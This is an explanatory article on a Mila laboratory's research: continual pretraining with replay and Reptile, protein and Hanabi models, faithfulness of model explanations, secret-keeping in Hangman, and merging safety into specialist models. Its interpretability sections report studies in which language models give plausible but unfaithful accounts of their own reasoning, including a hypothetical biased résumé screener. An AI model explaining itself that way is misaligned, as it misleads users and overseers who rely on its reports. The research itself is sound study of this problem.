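The first remedy is replay, which mixes stored examples from earlier training into each batch of new ones. If a quarter of every batch is old, each 100 billion new tokens come with about 33 billion old ones. Adding the five languages then takes about 630 billion tokens, still less than half as many as repeated retraining. If half of every batch is old, adding them takes 900 billion. Abbes and colleagues stored the old examples on disk, where space is cheap, so they didn't have to limit the collection to a few examples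 per task.

The second remedy is Reptile, a method that Alex Nichol, Joshua Achiam and John Schulman published in 2018. Every 500 batches, it compares the current weights $\theta_t$ with the weights 500 batches earlier and keeps only a tenth of the change:

$$\theta_t \leftarrow \theta_{t-500} + 0.1\,(\theta_t - \theta_{t-500})$$

A weight that has moved from 2.0 to 3.0 goes back to 2.1. This takes almost no extra computation. Riemer and colleagues introduced this combination of replay and Reptile, called meta-experience replay, in 2019 for much smaller networks.

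The purpose of Reptile here is to make the gradients of different batches point in similar directions. Gradient Episodic Memory, which Chandar had used in his doctorate, blocks steps whose gradient conflicts with an old task's. Reptile is instead supposed to lead the network to weights where such conflicts are rarer. Let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be the gradients of two batches at the same starting weights, and let $\beta$ be the step size. After a step on the first batch, the gradient of the second is approximately

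$$g_2 - \beta H_2 g_1$$

where $H_2$ is the table that describes how $g_2$ changes as the weights change. Averaged over both possible orders of the batches, the extra term equals $-\tfrac{\beta}{2}\nabla(g_1 \cdot g_2)$. Training moves the weights against the gradient, so this term pushes them toward a larger dot product $g_1 \cdot g_2$, where a step that helps one batch also helps the other.

The results for the largest model are below. Loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token, so lower is better. Accuracy is the average score on three English tests, which cover everyday situations, physical common sense and biomedical questions. This average was recalculated here from the individual scores.

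| Training of the 5.7-billion-weight model | Computation per new token | English loss just after English | English loss at the end | Average loss, three languages, at the end | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New data only | 1 | 1.90 | 2.00 | 1.47 | 69.3 |
| 25% replay | 1.33 | 1.20 | 1.30 | 1.08 | 75.6 |
| 50% replay | 2 | 1.10 | 1.17 | 0.97 | 72.9 |
| Reptile only | about 1 | 1.50 | 1.70 | 1.33 | 71.1 |
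| 25% replay and Reptile | about 1.33 | 0.95 | 1.11 | 0.91 | 76.8 |
| 50% replay and Reptile | about 2 | 0.90 | 1.05 | 0.86 | 77.1 |
| All three languages together, from scratch | – | – | – | – | 76.0 |

Replay and Reptile together gave the lowest losses, and the updated model outscored the one trained on everything at once by about one point. The paper's text gives the latter model's accuracy as 72.6%, which would make the lead 4.5 points, but that model's three test scores average 76.0%.

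It is less clear that replay helped the largest model by reducing forgetting. Its English loss rose by 0.10 between the end of English training and the end of German training, both without replay and with 25% replay. Nearly all the difference in English loss between the two runs existed before French training began, when the model had no earlier language to forget. Replay may have helped at that stage by giving the model more training on repeated English examples, but a drop from 1.90 to 1.20 is surprisingly large for that. The results for the smaller models are more consistent with replay reducing forgetting. With 1.1 billion weights, the English loss rose by 0.70 without replay and by only 0.28 with 25% replay.

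The reason Reptile helps is also uncertain. Ordinary training also takes one step after another, so it contains the same term that favors aligned gradients. Abbes and colleagues report losses and test scores rather than the dot products between gradients. Reptile might help simply because it keeps the weights from moving far.

Abbes and colleagues also asked whether a developer with extra computing power should use it for replay or for a larger model. They concluded that adding 25% replay is a better use than enlarging the model, but that enlarging the model is better than raising replay from 25% to 50%. The first conclusion is well supported. The 560-million-weight model with 50% replay reached an average loss of 2.29, against 2.50 for the 1.1-billion-weight model without replay, for about the same training computation. The smaller model also needs less computation to run after training.

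The second half depends heavily on the largest model. The 1.1-billion-weight model with 25% replay and the smaller model with 50% replay both reached an average loss of 2.29, but the smaller model used about three quarters as much computation. The conclusion reverses only because the average loss falls to 1.08 at 5.7 billion weights, a much bigger improvement than extra size usually brings.

The team also added Arabic and Japanese to the sequence for the 1.1-billion-weight model. With most methods, the model forgot more with five languages than with three, but with 50% replay and Reptile it ended up better at the earlier languages than it had been before. All of these runs used a fixed order of languages, and the team did not track which facts the models gained or lost. At the same conference, Yasaman Mahdaviyeh and colleagues presented a proof that replay can increase forgetting in some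 cases.

### Changing databases and unfamiliar partners

*CoPeP* (Patil, Malviya and colleagues, 2026) studies protein language models, which treat the chain of amino acids in a protein as text. Biologists add millions of sequences a year to the public database behind these models, and curators and automated checks remove millions of others, including some that turn out not to code for proteins. A model therefore sometimes ought to forget what it learned from earlier releases. The team used ten yearly releases, from 2015 to 2024, to update the 120-million-weight version of AMPLIFY, a protein model that Fournier and colleagues had published in 2024. The releases contain 580 million distinct entries in all.

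A sequence that survives many releases is more likely to be a real protein than one that soon disappears, so the database's history is useful for training. Using this history improved perplexity, a measure of how uncertain the model is about a hidden amino acid, by up to 7% compared with training on all the years together. Several lifelong learning methods also did better than continuing to train on each new release. The 7% gain is the best result on one measure and doesn't show an equal gain in predicting what proteins do, but it suggests that updating can have benefits besides saving computation.

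The laboratory's work on Hanabi, a cooperative card game with hidden hands, studies changes in partners and rules of thumb rather than changes in data. Earlier programs usually learned one version of the game, such as the two-player one, and developed private conventions that failed with unfamiliar partners. *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (Sudhakar, Nekoei and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that uses a small language model to encode text descriptions of the cards and hints. The program encodes each possible move separately and scores it against the situation, so adding a player adds a few lines of text and a few moves but doesn't require a new network.

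A single program trained this way could play games with two to five players. In the two-player game, copies trained only by self-play also did about as well with separately trained copies as with themselves, which earlier programs trained by self-play had not managed. A comparison program that was given the text but had a fixed list of moves adapted less well, so the text alone doesn't explain the result. The unfamiliar partners were all programs rather than people, and the tests measured how well the agent played with them without further learning. Sudhakar and colleagues suggest studying agents that adapt to a new partner over a few games, which would be closer to the lifelong learning in the name of Chandar's chair.

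## Faithful explanations: the laboratory's work on interpretability

Interpretability is the study of how to explain a model's behavior in terms people understand. Andreas Madsen led the laboratory's main work on it, with Siva Reddy and Chandar. The three published a survey of explanation methods for language models in 2022, and most of their later work was about how to tell whether an explanation is true.

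Suppose a company uses a language model to screen résumés. The model rejects an applicant and gives too little management experience as the reason, which sounds reasonable because her résumé shows very little. But adding five years of management experience doesn't change the model's answer, while changing "women's chess club" to "chess club" does. The explanation is plausible, meaning that people find it convincing, but it isn't faithful, because it doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. A recruiter who believed it would have no reason to suspect bias.

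People can judge plausibility by reading an explanation. Faithfulness is harder to judge, because nobody has the true explanation to compare it with.

### Masking the important words

Many explanation methods score each word of a text by how much it mattered to the model's answer. A common test of these scores is to hide ("mask") the highest-scoring words and see whether the model does worse than when random words are hidden. If the word "dull" led the model to classify a film review as negative, hiding it should lower the model's accuracy more than hiding "with".

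However, a model can also do badly because a text full of gaps is unlike anything it was trained on. RoBERTa, the language model in this study, learned language by filling in gaps, but models of this type usually train with only 12% or 15% of words hidden, whereas the test hides up to 100%. Training the model further on a task such as sorting reviews, with no words hidden, is also likely to make it forget how to handle gaps, an example of the catastrophic forgetting that Chandar studies elsewhere. Sara Hooker and colleagues had proposed retraining the model on masked texts before each measurement, but that takes a lot of computation, and the retrained model is no longer the one being explained.

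In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) added masking to ordinary task training. They left half of each training batch intact. For each text in the other half, they picked a masking rate at random between 0% and 100% and hid that share of the words. They then used a statistical test to check whether masked texts still produced unusual values inside the network.

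To score an explanation method, the researchers hide the top-ranked words, for example 10% of the text, recompute the scores on what remains, hide another 10%, and continue until nothing is left. Recomputing matters when a review contains both "great" and "superb", since either word can look unimportant while the other is visible. Write $r(x)$ for the model's performance after hiding a share $x$ of the words at random, and $e(x)$ for its performance after hiding the share that the explanation ranks highest. The score is

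$$F = \frac{\int_0^1 \big(r(x) - e(x)\big)\,dx}{\int_0^1 \big(r(x) - r(1)\big)\,dx}$$

The score is the area between the two curves divided by the area for an ideal explanation, which would immediately bring performance down to the level it reaches when every word is hidden. A score of 0% is no better than random, and 100% matches the ideal. Signed methods, which separate words that support an answer from words that count against it, can exceed 100%. This is because hiding only the supporting words can push the model to the wrong answer, making it perform worse than guessing.

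| Method of ranking words | Film reviews (%) | Synthetic questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient (size only) | 40.4 | 96.3 |
| Gradient times input, signed | −12.2 | 65.7 |
| Integrated gradient, signed | 105.6 | 136.3 |
| Leave-one-out, signed | 171.3 | 136.0 |
| Beam search | 187.3 | 139.2 |

The gradient methods estimate how much a tiny change to a word's representation would change the output. Leave-one-out hides each word by itself and records the effect. Beam search tries many orders of hiding words and keeps the most damaging ones. Its scores are high partly because it searches for the order that does best on this measure. Leave-one-out is better evidence that masking-based methods work well here, because it doesn't optimize the score directly.

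Across 16 data sets, the new training didn't reduce performance on ordinary texts, but it took up to about twice as long, and some runs on synthetic questions failed. When every word was hidden, normally trained models did worse than always guessing the most common answer, while models trained the new way did about as well as that guess.

Masked training makes faithfulness measurable, but it is less certain that it also makes explanations more faithful. The gradient method scored 40.4% on film reviews, against 26.1% in earlier work that used retraining, but the two figures come from different models. Madsen and colleagues couldn't compare their results with those of a normally trained model, because the measure isn't valid for one. The method also requires a developer to plan for it during training, and the experiments covered models that classify text rather than write it. ICML accepted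 the paper for its 2024 conference and gave it a spotlight award, which Chandar's publication list describes as the top 3.5%.

### Asking a model to explain itself

Chatbots explain their answers in fluent prose, and many companies give outsiders access only to a model's text, not its internal values. In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) designed a test of these explanations that requires only the model's text.

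In their résumé example, the researchers ask a model whether an applicant suits a senior software job, and it answers no. They then ask for a small edit that would change the answer to yes, and the model replaces a biology degree with one in computer science. Finally, they submit the edited résumé in a new conversation. If the model now answers yes, the explanation counts as faithful. Without a new conversation, the model might answer yes only because an earlier message had asked for it.

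Such an edit is called a counterfactual explanation. The team also asked models to list the words needed for an answer, or to black out those words. Either explanation counts as faithful if the model can no longer answer without those words.

The team tested Llama 2 (7 and 70 billion parameters), Falcon (7 and 40 billion) and Mistral (7 billion). The models judged 25,000 film reviews, answered 1,000 simple synthetic questions and 600 questions about stories, and decided whether one text followed from the other in 277 pairs. The team counted only questions that a model had first answered correctly.

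No model's explanations were reliably faithful. The larger Llama 2 gave faithful counterfactuals only for film reviews, and its lists of important words were faithful only for the synthetic questions and the text pairs. On film reviews, Mistral was far better than the others at listing important words, while the larger Falcon was better at blacking them out. Rewording the request made little difference to the larger Llama 2, so poor wording probably doesn't explain the failures. Madsen and colleagues concluded that people shouldn't trust self-explanations in general, including free-form ones that this test can't check.

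Passing the test can mean very little, as one of the paper's examples shows. The researchers gave Llama 2 a scathing review of a film about the Australian outlaw Ned Kelly and asked it to make the review positive with as few edits as possible, but it rewrote almost every sentence. The new review was positive, so the explanation counted as faithful, but a reader couldn't learn from it which words had made the original negative. Harry Mayne and colleagues found in 2025 that models usually changed far more than necessary. When told to make the smallest possible change, the models often changed too little to alter the answer.

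Failing the test is also ambiguous, because the model may have misunderstood the request or might have done better with a different one. Letitia Parcalabescu and Anette Frank object more fundamentally that such tests measure a model's self-consistency, not whether its explanation describes its reasoning. A model could pass by predicting what a person would say in both conversations. This objection seems correct, and it makes the negative results more informative than the positive ones, because an explanation that wrongly predicts the model's own behavior misleads the user whatever the cause.

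### The argument for new approaches

Himabindu Lakkaraju of Harvard University joined the three for a position paper, *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen et al., 2024), which starts from the premise that fairness statistics can't replace explanations. These statistics cover only attributes that someone has thought to measure, such as gender. One investigation found that a hospital that needed staff to type patient data into a computer was accepting only candidates with programming experience, which nobody would have thought to check in advance.

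They then argue that neither established approach gives reliably faithful explanations. The intrinsic approach builds models whose structure is itself the explanation, such as a decision tree that a person can follow. But in neural networks, usually only part of the structure is readable. In some networks, attention weights show how much each internal representation contributes to the answer. Researchers have often read these weights as the importance of each word, though earlier layers may have mixed several words into each representation. Madsen and colleagues add that most companies lack the expertise to build competitive models of this kind and use ready-made models instead.

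Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, disputes this premise. In a 2019 paper, published five years before Madsen's, Rudin argued that nobody should use black-box models for high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model is possible. An explanation that matched a black box perfectly would be equivalent to the model itself, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. Rudin also denied that interpretable models have to be less accurate. A supporter of Rudin would probably add that a network with one readable layer was never an interpretable model, so its failures don't count against the approach. Rudin's position is convincing for decisions based on a short table of facts, such as many loan applications. It is harder to apply to free text, where simple models such as decision trees aren't competitive. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) pursues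 the intrinsic approach there too.

The other established approach, called post-hoc, explains a model after training, whatever its design. Madsen and colleagues point out that different methods of scoring words often disagree about the same model. Another method, probing, looks for information such as parts of speech in a network's representations, but researchers have found this information just as readily in untrained networks. Madsen and colleagues accept that nobody can rule out a good post-hoc method appearing one day, but they object that without guarantees, nobody would know when one had appeared.

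Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out what the different parts of a network do, would probably dispute this. They would likely reply that much of the evidence concerns methods that find correlations, whereas they can change a value inside the network and see whether the output changes. Chandar later co-wrote a study that uses this approach.

The paper proposes three alternatives. The first is to train a model so that a chosen explanation method becomes faithful for it, for example by having one network select the important words and another answer from those words alone. However, the first network might learn to pick the first word whenever the answer is yes and the last word whenever it is no, and the second would then answer from that signal instead of the word's meaning. The second alternative is the masked training described above. Measuring faithfulness then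 takes little computation, so a program can search for the most faithful explanation. The third is to train models to explain themselves accurately. Madsen and colleagues consider this one dangerous at present because the people who write example explanations for training can't see how the model works, so training on their examples rewards explanations that sound right.

The paper ends with a warning about its own proposals. A new approach comes with new arguments that its explanations are faithful, and researchers unfamiliar with those arguments will be slow to find the flaws. Madsen and colleagues therefore want a specific, measurable definition of faithfulness for each kind of explanation. This is good advice, but the Ned Kelly example shows that a definition can be measurable and still be too easy to satisfy.

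### Tests since 2024

The models in the 2024 study are now several generations old, and newer results are more favorable. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measures whether a model's explanation helps other models predict its behavior. Explanations from every model helped, raising prediction accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points and reducing errors by 11% to 36.5%. Larger models in the Qwen 3 family did better, but size made no clear difference among commercial models.

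This changes the 2024 conclusion somewhat. Self-explanations now seem to help predict how a model will behave, but even the best ones removed only about a third of the prediction errors, so a user still can't rely on any single explanation. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) remains skeptical, arguing that a model writes its explanation by the same process as its answer and has no special access to how it produced that answer. It also argues that existing tests of faithfulness don't suit self-explanations. Other researchers have kept Madsen's test and are trying to improve the models, as in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025). Madsen and colleagues had suggested training a model on one kind of explanation and checking whether the others improved.

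*NeuroFaith* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2025), which Chandar co-authored, compares a model's explanations with what happens inside the model. Its first author, Milan Bhan, works at Sorbonne Université and the consultancy Ekimetrics in Paris. One task uses questions with a hidden middle step. To name the home country of the director of *Persona*, for example, a model can first identify Ingmar Bergman and then answer Sweden. If its explanation mentions Bergman, the researchers look for his name in the representations the model formed while reading the question, using a tool that translates them into words. They count the explanation as faithful if they find the name.

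| Model | Questions answered correctly (%) | Faithful explanations, correct answers (%) | Faithful explanations, wrong answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion weights | 7.1 | 48.4 | 57.6 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 16.6 | 60.8 | 55.0 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 22.3 | 68.8 | 60.2 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 21.2 | 51.1 | 32.6 |

Even when the final answer was correct, the researchers found the correct middle step inside the model only 48% to 65% of the time. The models may sometimes have associated the film directly with the country and supplied the director afterward. But this part of the study has a weakness that Chandar and his co-authors had criticized in probing, which is that a name can be present in a representation without affecting the answer. The translation tool can also miss a name that is there.

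The study's other experiment avoids this problem. It subtracts a concept, such as "business", from the model's internal state and measures the effect on the answer:

$$h \leftarrow h - \lambda c, \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1$$

Here $h$ is the internal state, $c$ is the direction that represents the concept and $\lambda$ sets how much of it to remove. If the explanation for filing an article under business news mentions four concepts, and removing three of them affects the model's confidence, the explanation scores 75%. (As printed, the formula counts a concept only if removing it raises the model's confidence, presumably a sign error.) On news articles, the middle-sized Gemma scored 96.0% when its answers were correct and the largest only 74.0%, so bigger models weren't always more faithful. Bhan and colleagues also found a direction in the internal state associated with faithfulness. Shifting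 the state along that direction during the questions with a middle step made 8% to 11% of the unfaithful explanations faithful.

Davide Baldelli, a doctoral student whom Chandar supervises with Amal Zouaq, studies a situation in which a model cannot report truthfully on its earlier reasoning. In ordinary chat interfaces, a model's private reasoning disappears after each reply. If it hosts a game of Hangman, it can think of a word, but by the next turn it has access only to the public conversation. Baldelli says the research aims to develop agents that can keep private information, reason about it and explain themselves accurately.

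Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, prove that such a host can't both keep a freely chosen word secret and stick to it. Suppose the conversation so far fits both "cat" and "car", and the player guesses T. The correct reply depends on the word, but the conversation is the same in both cases, so the model's probability of giving each reply is the same whichever word it chose. The proof applies only to hosts that really choose, not to one that uses the same word in every game.

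To test this, the researchers stopped each game after four turns and made copies of the conversation. In one copy they asked the model for its word. In each of the others they asked whether the word was a particular candidate. The five candidates all fit the game so far and included the word the model had revealed. Four open models confirmed their own word and rejected the other four candidates in 2% to 12% of games. When a program had the model update a short private note after every turn, the figure rose to between 76% and 100%. Results varied more between models when the model played a patient with a hidden illness for a medical student to diagnose. With the same kind of note, one model reached 96% but another only 18%.

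This affects what explanations a chatbot can give, though it doesn't test them. If a user asks why the chatbot made a choice several messages ago and its reasoning is gone, it can only reconstruct a reason. A private record of that reasoning would give it something to report, but researchers would still have to check that the report matched the record.

### AI safety

Mila lists AI alignment and trustworthy AI among Chandar's research topics. In the papers with Madsen, Chandar and his co-authors stress the risk of false confidence, in which people trust a system because its explanations are convincing. They want chatbot developers to measure how faithful a model's self-explanations are as part of developing it.

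The laboratory has also worked on keeping specialized models safe. Further training on medical or financial texts can make a language model more knowledgeable but also more willing to produce harmful answers. Megh Thakkar led a study of this problem with Chandar, Quentin Fournier and colleagues at IBM and elsewhere, which appeared at ACL in 2025. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (2024) presents a method called MergeAlign, which needs no further training. It starts with a base model $\theta$, a specialist version $\theta_d$ and a version $\theta_a$ that its developer has trained to follow instructions safely, and adds both sets of changes to the base:

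$$\hat\theta = \theta + (\theta_d - \theta) + (\theta_a - \theta)$$

If a weight is 1.0 in the base model, 1.3 in the specialist and 0.8 in the safe version, the merged weight is 1.0 + 0.3 − 0.2 = 1.1. Merging made versions of Llama 3 specialized in medicine and finance about as safe as the general-purpose model, with little loss of specialist skill. Inexpensive safety training of the specialists did worse. It made the medical model about 15% safer but didn't help the financial one, and it reduced specialist skill.

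Merging also made a programming model safer with little loss in performance, but it made a mathematics model worse at mathematics and less safe. The models had only 7 or 8 billion weights. The safety tests used general harmful requests, so a medical model could pass them and still give dangerous advice about a drug dose. Thakkar and colleagues plan to test for specialist dangers of this kind.
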